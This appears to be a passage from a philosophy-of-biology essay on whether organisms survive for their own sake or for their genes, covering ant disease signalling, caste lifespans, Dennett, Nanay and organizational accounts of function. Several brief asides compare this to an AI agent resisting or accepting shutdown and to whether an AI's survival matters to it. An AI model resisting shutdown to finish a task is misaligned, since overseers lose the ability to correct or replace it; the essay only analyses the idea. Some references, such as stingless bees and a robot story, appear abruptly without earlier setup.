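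Fatally infected pupae of the garden ant *Lasius neglectus* can't leave the nest on their own. Workers pull them out of their cocoons, bite them and disinfect them, which kills both the pupa and the fungus inside it. *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies* showed that workers find these pupae by chemicals on their surface, but left open whether the chemicals were just a side effect of being ill.

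Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, found that worker pupae actively signal that they are infected. They infected some pupae, gave others a sham treatment, and kept each pupa either alone or with two workers. Two surface chemicals increased only in infected pupae kept with workers. Infected pupae switched on their immune genes even when alone, so the immune response alone can't explain the increase. The researchers also fed the workers a form of carbon to distinguish the workers' chemicals from the pupa's own. Finally, they coated healthy pupae with extract from either signalling pupae or controls, and workers unpacked those coated with the signalling extract more often. For worker pupae, this last result was only just statistically significant.

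Queen pupae gave no signal, even though they received a much higher dose of the fungus. The amount of fungus in them peaked and then fell to about a third, whereas in worker pupae it kept rising over the experiment. Dawson and colleagues conclude that failure to control the infection triggers the signal, rather than the infection itself. This would explain the difference between queens and workers, but among the infected pupae the amount of fungus didn't predict how strong the signal was. Worker pupae may also signal whenever they have this infection, and queen pupae may never do so. The researchers leave open whether a queen pupa would signal if she couldn't control the infection.

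If the pupa really is about to die, it gives up very little by having itself destroyed, and so does the ant that leaves its nest a day before its death. With c close to zero, even a small benefit to relatives satisfies Hamilton's rule. The stingless bees are therefore better evidence that insects give up healthy lives for their kin.

### Lifespan and reproductive role

So far the evidence has been about how workers die. Inclusive fitness may also affect how long their bodies last.

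In the ant *Harpegnathos saltator*, workers duel when the queen dies, and the winners begin to lay eggs and become gamergates. *Insulin signaling in the long-lived reproductive caste of ants* (Yan, Opachaloemphan and colleagues, 2022) reports a median lifespan of 217 days for ordinary workers and about 1,100 days for gamergates. If researchers move a gamergate into a colony with established egg-layers, the workers there attack her and she turns back into a worker, with smaller ovaries and a shorter expected lifespan.

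| *Harpegnathos* ant | Median lifespan |
|---|---|
| Ordinary worker | 217 days |
| Gamergate | about 1,100 days |
| Gamergate turned back into a worker | 188 days |
| Worker nestmates of those that turned back | 184 days |

These ants don't change their genes when they change roles, so the difference in lifespan must come from how their bodies use them. Gamergates' longer lives are also the opposite of what Kirkwood's disposable soma theory might lead us to expect, since eggs use up resources that could go into repair. Yan and colleagues found a possible explanation. A gamergate's brain makes more insulin, which promotes egg production but in most animals also shortens life. But her ovaries make a protein that blocks some of insulin's effects. As a result, in her fat body, an organ much like a liver, the branch of the insulin pathway linked to ageing is less active, while the branch that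 supports egg production stays on. The researchers didn't show that this makes gamergates live longer, though it fits what happens in other species.

Queens in many species are reputed to outlive their workers by years or decades. Some do live a long time, and the record for harvester ants is 42 years. But Jaimes-Nino and Oettler (2025), in *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, found that the evidence is often poor. Of 78 studies of queen lifespan, 52 relied on a single queen or gave no sample size. One often-cited black garden ant queen is said to have lived for 28¾ years, but her keeper wrote that he caught her in August 1931 and kept her until April 1950, which is less than 19 years.

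Jaimes-Nino and Oettler had three species left after keeping only those with more than one queen and more than one worker on record, and one species from each genus. In two, queens or other egg-layers lived about four times as long as workers, though in one of these the workers may have died early because researchers had handled them. In the third, *Cardiocondyla obscurior*, the workers are completely sterile and live about as long as the queens. So the link between reproduction and lifespan is strong in *Harpegnathos* but does not hold generally. Even in *Harpegnathos*, Jaimes-Nino and Oettler point out, it is hard to tell whether laying eggs or being dominant explains the longer lifespan.

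Selection favours long-lived queens because their early offspring are workers, which mostly don't breed. A young colony produces only workers, in some species for three to eight years. A queen that died before her colony raised new queens and males would have passed on almost none of her genes, so selection against early ageing stays strong for much longer in queens than in animals that breed as soon as they mature.

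### Do workers maintain themselves only while they are useful?

These findings strengthen the case that self-maintenance is instrumental in the historical sense. They also count against Jaeger's view of self-sacrifice as an exception, because Hamilton's rule applies throughout a worker's life. The same calculation implies that the worker in the example should die to save four full siblings but stay alive if she could save only three. Bodily upkeep also seems to follow inclusive fitness in *Harpegnathos*, and the termites become more ready to die as their work becomes less valuable.

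Ants provide better evidence on the conditional sense than castrated salmon did. A *Harpegnathos* ant that loses her reproductive role goes back to living about as long as a worker. This is a little like the AI agent that stops resisting shutdown when a better system is ready to take over.

The comparison isn't exact. The ant that turned back into a worker still eats and repairs herself, and she may still help the colony. Nor has anyone shown that her life is shorter because she is less useful, since the stress of being attacked by her nestmates could also explain it. A better test would be to see what a worker does when she can no longer help any relatives. Thompson's example of an ant that eventually dies outside her colony doesn't settle this, because we can't tell from her death whether she stopped maintaining herself or was unable to manage alone. Enactivists could also say that it is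 the colony that maintains itself, in which case a worker's death might be part of its upkeep.

The evidence suggests that workers don't reason about what is best for their genes. If they did, they should not destroy a healthy young queen. Yet when Dawson and colleagues coated healthy queen pupae with the extract from signalling worker pupae, workers also unpacked these more often. They responded to the smell, which in nature is usually a good guide to which pupae are dying. Similarly, a bee can sting when she smells alarm pheromone without any idea of her genes, or of her own death as a means to anything. An AI agent that avoids shutdown because it has worked out that it couldn't otherwise finish its task is reasoning about survival as a means to an end, which none of these insects needs to do.

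## Does a history of selection give an organism its purpose?

Natural selection can explain why a salmon breaks down its own body to breed and why an old termite bursts to defend its nest. A defender of parity concludes that organisms survive for the sake of their genes. An enactivist can accept the biology but object that it concerns the organism's ancestors. On this view, a living salmon has its own body to maintain, and past selection may have nothing to do with what its survival is for.

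### How a trait works and why it evolved

In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started to migrate on the night of 25 August. One answer is that the shortening days had made the bird ready to leave and a cold front then triggered its departure. Another is that warblers eat insects, so birds that stayed for the winter would have starved, and today's warblers inherited their habits from birds that left. Mayr called the shortening days and the cold front proximate causes, and the history of selection an ultimate cause. Both answers are true, and a complete explanation of the migration includes them both.

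In Mayr's sense, an "ultimate" cause is only one further back in time, though the word misleadingly suggests a deeper purpose. If we hear that gene replication is the ultimate cause of a bird's behaviour and take it to be the bird's ultimate goal, the parity argument can seem stronger than it is.

Two years later, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops during the animal's life, what it contributes to survival and reproduction, and how it evolved. The last two can have different answers. If farmers drain the marsh where a bird spends the winter, flying there no longer helps it survive or reproduce, even though the habit evolved because it once did.

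Dennett claimed that we can't say what an animal wants or believes without assuming something about what it evolved to do. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, objects that people credited animals with thoughts and wants for centuries before anybody had a theory of evolution.

Dennett's best reason for bringing in evolution was that we need it to identify mistakes. Suppose an animal snaps up passing flies and sometimes a bit of windblown bark. Snapping up the bark is a mistake only if the animal is after flies rather than anything small and dark. Dennett would point out that the snapping evolved because it caught flies. Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it also catches flies in other ways but ignores any bark it comes across elsewhere, that is good evidence that it is after flies.

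Bennett does give evolution a smaller role. Suppose we have seen an animal get food by running, swimming and climbing, and want to know whether it will dig for food that is underground. We have reason to expect that it will only if something explains why it has so many ways of getting food. Selection could explain this, because animals with such abilities left more young, but so could learning. Bennett thinks an animal that learned but had never evolved would be biologically absurd, though the idea is coherent, and we could still predict the animal's behavior from what it wanted.

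In reply, Dennett agreed that either evolution or learning could support such predictions, and couldn't see why Bennett thought this was very different from his own view. But he doubted that there is a firm line between an animal that really wants food and one with a long list of reflexes that happen to bring it food. That seems right, but it doesn't support the claim that wants depend on evolution, because wherever we draw the line, we can draw it by looking at what the animal does.

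Bennett's standard is also awkward for enactivists. He would credit an animal with a want only if the want connects behaviours that have nothing simpler in common. The bacterium that swims toward sugar follows a single rule about whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling, so it probably doesn't want sugar in Bennett's sense. An enactivist would have to say that something can matter to a bacterium without the bacterium wanting it.

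### Contraception and the neutered cat

Bennett's method suggests that we can tell whether organisms pursue the replication of their genes by looking at what they do when their evolved dispositions no longer lead to replication.

Sexual desire evolved because it led to children. A couple who use contraception act on the desire but deliberately prevent the result that explains why they have it. If people generally had the goal of spreading their genes, men would compete for the chance to donate sperm, but clinics have to advertise for donors. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides make the general point that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness.

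Contraception might be a special case, because humans can reflect on their desires and reject them. A neutered cat can't reflect in this way. It can't have kittens and usually has no relatives to help, yet it still runs from dogs, washes itself and heals. Like the castrated salmon, it keeps doing what its ancestors did, although this no longer helps to replicate its genes.

The cat pursues food, warmth and fluttering prey, even when doing so makes it less likely to survive. A cat with a full bowl at home still goes out and stalks birds it doesn't need for food, exposing itself to traffic. Neutered cats also tend to overeat and become fat, which can shorten their lives. If these cases show that the cat isn't pursuing kittens, they also show that it isn't pursuing a long life.

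An enactivist can answer that self-maintenance doesn't have to be something the cat has in mind. The cat's cells replace their worn-out parts and its blood clots when it is cut, whatever the cat wants. This is a fair answer, but the defender of parity can say the same about gene replication. We therefore can't tell from the cat's present behaviour which of the two its body is for. We have to either find the answer in the cat's history or explain why self-maintenance is a better candidate than reproduction for the purpose of a body that nobody designed.

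### Can selection explain why this organism has its traits?

Dennett held that our thoughts get their meaning from natural selection, much as a computer's states get theirs from a programmer. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, raises two objections to this comparison. They also matter for survival, since defenders of parity rely on selection to explain what organisms do.

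Nanay's first objection is that selection may not explain any individual's traits. The objection comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates Sober's position with a woman called Rose, who strongly prefers partners with blue eyes. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but not why Thom, her current partner, has them, because his eyes were already blue when she met him.

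Sober thinks natural selection is like Rose. Suppose a bacterium divides into one cell that can repair its membrane and one that can't because of a mutation. The defective cell dies, and the other divides again. According to Sober, the resulting cells can repair their membranes because they inherited the ability from their parent, and they would have inherited it even if the defective cell had lived. Selection explains why repair is common among bacteria, but not why a particular bacterium repairs itself.

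The philosopher Karen Neander replied that, besides removing failures, selection can make a complicated trait much more likely to arise. Suppose a repair system needs two mutations, each occurring in one cell division in a million. Both will occur in the same division only once in a trillion. But if the first is useful on its own, selection can spread it through a population of a million cells. The second should then occur about once per generation in a cell that already has the first. Neander calls this cumulative selection, and accepts that Sober is right about selection that doesn't build on its earlier results.

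Neander and Sober don't clearly disagree about this example. People who share Sober's view can accept that selection explains how the repair system arose and spread, and deny only that selection explains why a particular cell has that system rather than an alternative. Cheng, in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, thinks the two sides are often answering different, legitimate questions.

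Even on the narrower question, Sober's argument has a weak point, its test for when selection explains a trait. By this test, selection explains why a cell has one trait and not another only if the same cell would have had the other trait under different selection. In Sober's example, the cell would never have existed under different selection, so the test isn't met. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, argues that the test is too strict.

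Suppose I can't get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Both help explain why I am stuck. But either would have stopped me without the other, so by Sober's test neither explains it. Birch also gives a biological case. A moth inherits dark wings from its dark parents. If its parents had been pale, predators would have eaten them before they bred, so the moth would never have existed, let alone been pale. The test then implies that the parents' genes don't explain the moth's colour, which is absurd.

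Witteveen defends Sober and thinks that Birch misunderstands questions of the form "why this and not that?" Nanay also tried to refute Sober in 2005, arguing that when food is short, a mother with a useful trait may survive only because her rivals die. If they had lived, she would have died and her offspring would not have had the trait. Witteveen replies that her offspring would not have existed, so they would not have had a different trait either. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, similarly argues that Nanay talks past Sober.

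Sober's claim also seems to have exceptions. Cheng mentions horizontal gene transfer, in which one bacterium acquires a gene from another without being its offspring. Selection can spread a gene for resisting a poison among the bacteria in a pond, which makes a bacterium that lacks the gene more likely to pick it up. That bacterium existed before it acquired the gene, so under different selection the same cell could have remained without it.

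Nanay's first objection does little to weaken Dennett's argument, whether or not selection explains why individuals have the traits they do. As Nanay acknowledges, Dennett needs only the claim that selection explains why humans in general have minds that represent the world. Nanay thinks even this claim is in doubt if selection only removes failures. But Neander's reply answers this fairly well, because selection does more than remove failures if it makes later mutations more useful and more likely.

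The parity argument can also make do with a claim about populations. However, concern for survival is supposed to belong to individuals. If Sober is right, a particular bacterium repairs itself because of what it inherited and how its chemistry works, and the rivals that died have nothing to do with it. An enactivist could use this to argue that selection tells us about a kind of organism, and not about what is at stake for any member of it. (Training changes one and the same AI, so the enactivist couldn't use this argument to separate an AI from its training.)

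### Corkscrews and hearts

Nanay's second objection is that Dennett would still face a problem even if selection did explain an individual's traits, because many things help explain something without giving it a purpose. For example, Nanay's shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but we wouldn't say that its colour derives from his care with the coffee.

For one thing to get its purpose from another, the connection between them must be tighter. Someone who makes a corkscrew to open wine bottles gives it that function, even if it breaks before anyone uses it. Most corkscrews are mass-produced, so whoever designed the one in your drawer designed its type rather than that individual corkscrew.

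Similarly, Dennett holds that your heart has the function of pumping blood because selection favoured your ancestors' hearts for pumping blood. This works only if your heart is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay considers three ways Dennett might establish that, and thinks he has no satisfactory way to do so.

Defining hearts as the organs whose function is to pump blood would make the argument circular, because the argument is supposed to explain why your heart has that function.

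Hearts vary too much in shape and structure to be defined by them. A fish's heart has one auricle, a frog's has two, and a bird's has two auricles and two separate ventricles. Even within a species, a badly malformed heart may neither look like a normal one nor pump properly, yet it is still a heart.

The remaining option is to classify traits by descent. Your heart and your grandmother's are the same type because the genes involved in making yours are copies of hers. But an eagle's wing descends in the same way from an ancient amphibian's foreleg, and the two aren't the same type. Counting only recent ancestors would exclude the amphibian's foreleg, but also its eyes, which do seem to be the same type of thing as the eagle's. The difference is that selection continued to favour eyes for seeing, while it came to favour forelimbs for flying instead of walking. So how far back we may go depends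 on what selection favoured the trait for. Nanay takes this to be the trait's function, and concludes that the argument is circular again.

Neander and Alex Rosenberg replied in 2012 that we can start with lineages. Your heart, your mother's and your grandmother's belong to one line of descent, and selection has favoured different effects along different stretches of it. The effect favoured on a given stretch determines both the type of organ there and what it is for, so we don't need to know one to work out the other. Nanay (2012), in *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context*, answers that we can't pick out the lineage without already counting the organ in your mother's chest as a heart.

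Neander and Rosenberg have the stronger argument. The claim that selection favoured forelimbs for flying is about which ancestors left more young and why. We could establish it without saying what any present wing is supposed to do, so defining a wing's function as what selection favoured it for is not circular. We can also often trace a lineage physically. When a bacterium divides, each daughter gets part of the parent's membrane, so we can follow the membrane from parent to daughter without first deciding what membranes are for.

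Bodies with many organs are a harder case, because a child's heart doesn't grow from a piece of its mother's. Rosenberg and Neander (2009), in *Are Homologies (Selected Effect or Causal Role) Function Free?*, argued that biologists often rely on an organ's selected function when they decide which organs share a line of descent. Nanay could fairly cite this against their later reply. DiFrisco and Ramsey (2023), in *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation*, say that biology still lacks a systematic way of dividing organisms into traits. They warn that dividing them by what selection favoured may make it true by definition that most traits are adaptations. So Nanay has identified a real problem, but it seems to be about where one trait ends and another begins, and it is least serious for something as basic as a cell maintaining its own membrane.

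Nanay's own theory defines function without reference to history. Roughly, he thinks that pumping blood is your heart's function if, in circumstances close to the actual ones, your heart would pump blood and this would contribute to your inclusive fitness. How close the circumstances must be depends on what we are trying to explain. As enactivists would want, this makes function depend on the present organ and not on its ancestors, but Nanay's standard is inclusive fitness, not survival. On his theory, a honeybee's sting could have the function of defending the nest even though using it kills the bee. So we can deny that history determines function and still think that organs are for spreading genes.

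If Nanay is right, Dennett has failed to prove that people and computers are alike. Nanay adds that his argument doesn't show that computers can't think, or that their thoughts would mean something in a different way from ours.

### Thompson and Dennett on design

Dennett and the enactivists argued about organisms directly in 2011, when a journal published his commentary on Thompson's book *Mind in Life* together with Thompson's reply. In the commentary, *Shall we tango?*, Dennett (2011) calls the ideas Thompson defends "valuable correctives" to textbook simplifications, but denies that they are revolutionary. He says reformers like himself had already allowed for them.

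They disagreed most directly about what Dennett calls the design stance, working out how something behaves by assuming it has a good design for some purpose. We take this stance toward an alarm clock when we press the button marked "snooze" without knowing anything about the circuits. Dennett said the stance works exactly as well for organisms.

Thompson (2011), in *Reply to Commentaries*, doesn't dispute that the design stance works. He objects that it treats an organism as something that outside conditions have shaped and now control, and so leaves out its autonomy, the way it produces and maintains its own organisation. He also thinks Dennett confuses a way of looking at organisms with what they are. We can usefully treat a bacterium as if somebody had designed it, but it doesn't follow that the bacterium is a natural artefact.

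That is a good point against anyone who argues from the success of the design stance alone. But it also applies to autonomy, since Thompson accepts that what counts as a system, and whether it counts as autonomous, depends partly on our interests. Dennett asked why we can't describe an organism both as a source of its own activity and as a device that turns inputs into outputs. Thompson agrees that we can, but thinks only a description in terms of autonomy reveals the patterns that arise from inside the organism.

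An engineer looking at the bacterium swimming toward sugar would find sensors and motors, and could work out why it tumbles when the sugar level falls. The sugar also feeds the processes that build those sensors and motors. This is easy to overlook, but the engineer could add it to the description, as one could for a factory that made its own machines. The design stance therefore doesn't have to leave out self-production.

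Dennett was also unimpressed by autopoiesis as a theory. He thought it was a more general version of the theory that all organisms consist of cells, and that a cell biologist would learn nothing from it. Thompson replies that the cell theory doesn't explain how a network of chemical processes could make itself into an individual or assemble from simpler parts. He mentions origin-of-life research that used the idea of autopoiesis to design tiny self-producing chemical systems. Thompson seems to be right here, because knowing that cells come from cells doesn't explain where the first cell came from.

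They also disagreed about what can be an agent. Dennett was willing to count large molecules, such as the motor proteins that haul cargo along fibres inside a cell and the enzymes that correct copying errors. Thompson applies the three conditions from *Defining Agency*, which require an agent to produce itself, to be the source of its own interactions and to generate its own norms. Bacteria that swim toward food meet all three, but genes, motor proteins and enzymes meet none, because the cell makes them and keeps them supplied. Thompson says that if we call a motor protein an agent, we might as well call planets orbiting the sun agents too.

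Comparing motor proteins to planets goes too far. Motor proteins are the way they are because moving cargo helped cells survive and reproduce, and no such explanation applies to a planet's orbit. Like a corkscrew, a motor protein can have a function without being an agent. But Thompson is right that neither genes nor proteins maintain themselves, and this undermines the view of genes as masters that built bodies to serve them.

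The parity argument only requires that genes benefit, and a beneficiary doesn't have to be an agent. In Dennett's story about the robot, you are the beneficiary, but you do nothing until 2401. Thompson's argument does count against the suggestion that purposes start with the genes and pass from them to the organism. If a gene can't have purposes and a bacterium can, the bacterium can't have got its purposes from its genes.

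### Which came first, self-maintenance or replication?

Enactivists also argue that self-maintenance can't owe its purpose to selection, because it had to come first. Maturana and Varela held that something has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce. If selection works only on things that reproduce, and only self-maintaining things can reproduce, then self-maintenance had to exist before selection could begin.

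Thompson defends part of this by distinguishing two meanings of "replicator". If a replicator is anything that reliably gets copied, then many things besides genes are replicators. If it is something that copies itself by its own power, then only a whole reproducing organism is a replicator, and genes aren't, because DNA left in a jar of water makes no copies.

However, selection doesn't require things that copy themselves by their own power. Nanay discusses clay crystals, some of which grow faster than others in the same pool. Eventually the fastest-growing kind may be the only one left. The crystals have no metabolism and repair nothing, yet this is a simple kind of selection. The selection isn't cumulative, because the winning crystal has the same structure at the end as it had at the start.

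Molecules can accumulate changes over many rounds of selection even if they have no boundary and do nothing to maintain themselves. In 1967, Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA from a virus into a test tube with an enzyme that copies it and a supply of building blocks. They repeatedly transferred a little of the mixture to a fresh tube, which favored the RNA that was copied fastest. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length, because shorter strands take less time to copy.

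So selection doesn't require self-maintaining individuals. But the molecules still depended on self-maintaining organisms, because the enzyme came from infected bacteria and the experimenters regularly replenished the supplies. Spiegelman's RNA also became simpler, whereas an account of the origin of life has to explain how things became more complex.

Many researchers think that something similar happened on the early Earth without an experimenter, and that replicating molecules came first. RNA is a promising candidate because it can carry a sequence and speed up chemical reactions, so one strand might have helped to copy another. Bodies would have come later, when strands inside a membrane left more copies than strands outside. This fits Dawkins's picture of bodies as vehicles well. The main difficulty is explaining how the building blocks could have formed and stayed concentrated enough,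 for long enough, without anything to maintain a supply.

Others think self-maintaining chemistry came first. On this view, sets of reactions that sustained one another became enclosed in simple membranes. These early cells, or protocells, grew and sometimes split. At first they had no genes, and a new protocell resembled its parent only because it received a similar mixture of molecules. But such loose inheritance would have copied useful changes badly, so improvements could easily have been lost before they spread.

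If the protocells came first, the earliest of them maintained themselves without any history of selection, so their self-maintenance wasn't instrumental in the historical sense. This helps the enactivist, because self-maintenance could then exist without having served anything further. But these protocells would not have lasted. If each had a 5% chance of breaking up on any given day, only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, would be left after 100 days. Their way of maintaining themselves could persist only if they split into similar protocells at least as fast as they broke up. Once they did, ways of holding together that led to more splitting would have spread. Whatever the first protocells were like, a modern bacterium's repair enzymes are the result of billions of years of such selection.

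Knowing whether self-maintenance or replication came first wouldn't settle what self-maintenance is for now. Feathers existed before birds could fly, and probably kept their owners warm, but a swift's long wing feathers are now for flying. Similarly, self-maintenance could have come first and later become a means to reproduction. Or replicating molecules could have come first, and the bodies that formed around them could later have come to have something at stake themselves.

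### What follows for an AI's origins

Enactivists have a reasonable case that an organism's stake in its own survival doesn't depend on its origins. Suppose chemists built a bacterium molecule by molecule, identical to one in a pond. It would have no ancestors, so its membrane repair would not be a product of selection. Yet it would die without that repair, just as the pond bacterium would. Anyone who thinks the pond bacterium has something at stake because of what it is doing now should think the same of the synthetic one.

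A defender of parity can accept this and apply the same reasoning to AI. If selection doesn't make an organism's survival a mere means to copying its genes, then design or training doesn't make an AI's survival a mere means to whatever its developers wanted. We would have to look at what the AI is doing now. The bacterium from the laboratory makes this argument hard to reject, because it is also an artefact designed for a purpose, and this doesn't seem to make its situation any less precarious.

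Thompson doesn't need to resist it. He agrees with Dennett that people could in principle design AI systems that explore the world and devise their own categories, provided the systems were autonomous in the way a living cell is. So his objection to today's AI has to be that it doesn't produce and maintain itself, not just that somebody designed it. Critics who object to where an AI's goals came from need a different argument from Thompson's.

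Enactivists could appeal to who controls the AI at present. Bennett noticed that Dennett's vending machine differs from an animal in this respect. The machine's states change their meaning in Panama because its new owners want something different from it, which is a fact about their present wishes, not the machine's origin. Natural selection can change what later generations are like, but it can't give a living animal a new goal. The operators of an AI agent can often give it one by changing its instructions. An enactivist could therefore say that an AI's goals belong to other people in a way that an organism's don't, without mentioning how either came about.

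This objection is stronger than the one about origins, but it applies in degrees. A person can train a dog to want new things, and the dog's wants are still its own. An agent that ran for months under instructions nobody could change would be less subject to its operators than the dog is to its owner. It still wouldn't produce itself, so the enactivist must again rely on self-production.

The appeal to consistency creates a problem for the parity side too. If origins don't settle what survival is to an organism, the gene-centred view can't settle it either. A defender of parity then has to rely on cases like the spawning salmon, and explain why the neutered cat isn't a counterexample.

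## What maintains itself: the organism, the lineage or the colony?

A spawning salmon, like the fasting octopus, does more to end its life than to maintain it. This is a problem for an enactivist who says that what matters is how the salmon maintains itself now, whatever the history that produced it. If all the salmon's norms come from self-maintenance, spawning can be right for it only if what maintains itself is something larger that the salmon is part of.

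Philosophers of biology have argued about a narrower version of this problem since the late 1990s. They disagree about what gives a part of an organism its function, and whether self-maintenance can explain the functions of parts used for reproduction.

### What gives a kidney its function

A kidney filters waste from the blood and also adds a little to the body's weight, but only the filtering is its function. The *organizational account* explains this by looking at what the kidney contributes to the body that keeps it going. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, hold that a trait has a function in a system if and only if:

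1. the trait contributes to maintaining the system's organization, meaning the way its parts depend on one another;
2. that organization helps to produce and maintain the trait;
3. the system produces different parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

The kidney meets all three conditions. It filters the blood to a state the other organs can tolerate, the body grew it and supplies it with oxygen, and the heart and lungs make their own contributions.

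Oxygen also helps to maintain the body, but the body doesn't produce it, so on this account oxygen is useful without having a function. A kidney stone has no function either, because it does nothing to maintain the body that produces it. A kidney that stops filtering is dysfunctional, because the body still maintains it but it no longer helps to maintain the body. A part can have a function without being indispensable. People can live without sight, but eyes have a function because much of what a sighted person does depends on seeing.

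Mossio and colleagues, like enactivists, derive norms from what a system has to do to go on existing. They apply this even to a candle flame, which has to stay hot enough to keep burning. They deny only that parts of the flame have functions, because the flame doesn't produce distinct parts that do different jobs. Thompson also requires adaptivity, so he would not extend norms to a flame.

This account suits enactivists because it doesn't refer to ancestors or offspring. On this account, a sterile mule's kidney has its function for the same reason a horse's does.

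### What semen does for the animal that makes it

A stallion's body produces semen, but the semen doesn't help to maintain his body. It helps to bring a foal into existence, but the foal's body didn't produce it. So the semen doesn't meet all three conditions in any single animal.

In 2009, Mossio and colleagues accepted that reproductive traits have no function for the individual. They suggested that these traits might have a function in a larger system of many organisms, but admitted that there was still no theory of such systems.

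The account has the same trouble with organisms that destroy themselves. The surge of stress hormones in a spawning salmon does more to break down its body than to maintain it, and an exploding ant's weapon destroys the body that built it. If we consider only the individual, neither the surge nor the bursting has a function on this account.

*Biological organization and cross-generation functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) reviews some philosophers' earlier definitions of function that would cover reproduction. Gerhard Schlosser's 1998 definition concerns whether a trait helps to bring about more of the same trait. Semen fertilises an egg, the egg grows into a male, and the male makes semen. A heart pumps blood, which keeps the heart itself in existence. Schlosser counts both as self-reproduction, whether the later trait is in the same animal or a new one. Peter McLaughlin's 2001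 definition is similar but adds that the trait's effect must bring about more of the trait by being good for some system.

Schlosser's definition easily covers both the salmon and the ant. The salmon's hormone surge fuels spawning, and some of the young grow up to have the same surge. When the ant bursts, it helps save the nest, and the queen then produces more workers that can burst. The worker's lack of offspring doesn't matter because the definition applies to the trait rather than the animal.

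McLaughlin has more difficulty with the salmon, because something has to benefit from the surge. The adult fish doesn't benefit, and although the young do in a way, they don't exist yet when the surge begins.

A definition that follows the trait can also include too much. Cells in a tumour have traits that lead to more tumour cells with the same traits. Saborido and colleagues point out that Schlosser and McLaughlin might therefore have to say those traits have a function, even though the tumour is killing the patient. McLaughlin could reply that the tumour isn't good for the patient, but would then need to explain why the tumour can't be the system that benefits.

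### Delancey's two kinds of function

Craig Delancey objected in 2006 that Schlosser had obscured a real difference. A heart helps to keep itself going by pumping blood, whereas semen helps to produce new semen in a different animal. Delancey therefore proposed that a trait has a *self-sustaining* function if its effect helps to keep that same trait in existence, and a *self-reproducing* function if its effect helps to produce another trait of the same type.

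On this view, a salmon's gut has a self-sustaining function while the fish feeds at sea, and its hormone surge has a self-reproducing one. The ant's weapon also has a self-reproducing function, because the later weapons belong to her younger sisters.

This seems an accurate description of both animals, but it doesn't resolve the dispute between enactivists and defenders of parity. A salmon's heart both keeps the fish alive and gets it upstream to spawn, so it has both kinds of function by Delancey's definitions. Those definitions leave open whether the heart keeps the fish alive so that it can spawn, and what the fish ought to do when staying alive and spawning conflict.

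### Parent and offspring as one system

Saborido and colleagues wanted a single definition. They could have got one by saying that a species or lineage maintains itself as an organism does, and that semen contributes to this. Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard had proposed something similar in 2002. Delancey replied that a species has no clear boundary or stable form, and that it is hard to see how its own organization could make it one thing. Saborido and colleagues leave that proposal aside and argue that we have misunderstood what it takes for an individual to maintain itself.

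A salmon replaces its matter throughout its life, and the adult looks very different from the fish that hatched. We still count them as one self-maintaining system because the earlier stages pass their organization on to the later ones through an unbroken material connection. Parents and offspring have such a connection too, since the egg and sperm are parts of the parents that become part of the offspring. Saborido and colleagues conclude that a parent and its offspring together make up one self-maintaining organization that lasts longer than either of them. Whether we consider the individual or the pair is a matter of "zooming". On this view, semen meets the original conditions because it helps maintain the longer-lived organization that produces it.

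They support this with an argument from chemistry. Suppose a simple protocell has 1,000 molecules in its membrane and loses 50 an hour. If it makes 40 an hour, it shrinks until it falls apart. If it makes 60, it grows and eventually divides. It stays the same size only if it makes exactly 50. Bich, in *Biological Organization* (2024), describes a 2001 experiment on this balance in tiny sacs made of a fatty acid. Since an exact balance is unlikely, Saborido and colleagues argue that the first cells usually maintained themselves by reproducing.

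This is convincing for a bacterium. When it divides, it leaves no corpse, and it would be arbitrary to call either daughter cell the original. It is less convincing for a salmon. A young salmon that makes more tissue than it loses grows bigger, and turning part of that tissue into eggs takes a separate process.

Parents and offspring also differ from the stages of one life in that they can be alive at the same time and compete. An octopus mother that survived might eat her own young. If mother and young were one self-maintaining system, one stage of the system would be eating another. Saborido and colleagues anticipate the objection that parent and offspring can coexist, and reply that it only matters whether the organization passes from one to the other. This follows from their criterion, but it means that a self-maintaining system can have parts with conflicting interests, which makes it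 harder to say what is good for the system.

On this account, the salmon's fatal effort helps replace one fish with others that continue the same organization. *Conserving Functions across Generations* extends the idea to heredity, which it defines as the conservation of functional elements from one generation to the next, whether or not they are genes. So an enactivist who accepts the longer-lived system doesn't have to agree with Dawkins that bodies exist for the good of genes.

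The ant is a harder case because she has no offspring. She grew from the queen's egg, so there is a material connection from the queen to her, but it ends with her. Her bursting helps her mother and sisters, so the self-maintaining system would have to include the whole family. Artiga and Martínez mention a similar case in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*. Greylag geese have calls that stop their goslings from trying to fly too soon. The calls don't help the parent, and they aren't part of making a gosling either. Saborido and colleagues didn't discuss social behaviour of this kind.

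### Does the longer-lived system bring history back?

Artiga and Martínez think that the organizational account can cover semen only by becoming the kind of account it was supposed to replace.

Artiga and Martínez consider the semen of one donkey alive today. To have a function, it has to help maintain a system that in turn produces it. But this semen can't have helped to produce itself. The donkey exists, and makes semen, because its father's and grandfather's semen fertilized eggs. So today's semen has its function because earlier semen helped the donkey's ancestors to reproduce, and because this explains why today's semen exists. Artiga and Martínez point out that philosophers who define functions by history have always said exactly this.

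If they are right, the organizational account loses what was supposed to be its main advantage. Mossio and colleagues had objected that historical accounts explain nothing about what a trait is doing now. But by this reasoning the donkey's semen would have its function even if it never fertilised anything.

Artiga and Martínez say the only way to avoid this is to claim that the semen of all the donkeys in a lineage is literally one thing, scattered across the generations, so that it could help to produce itself. They call this "outlandish", and add that it would make a man's sperm the same sperm as his father's, although his heart would be a different heart.

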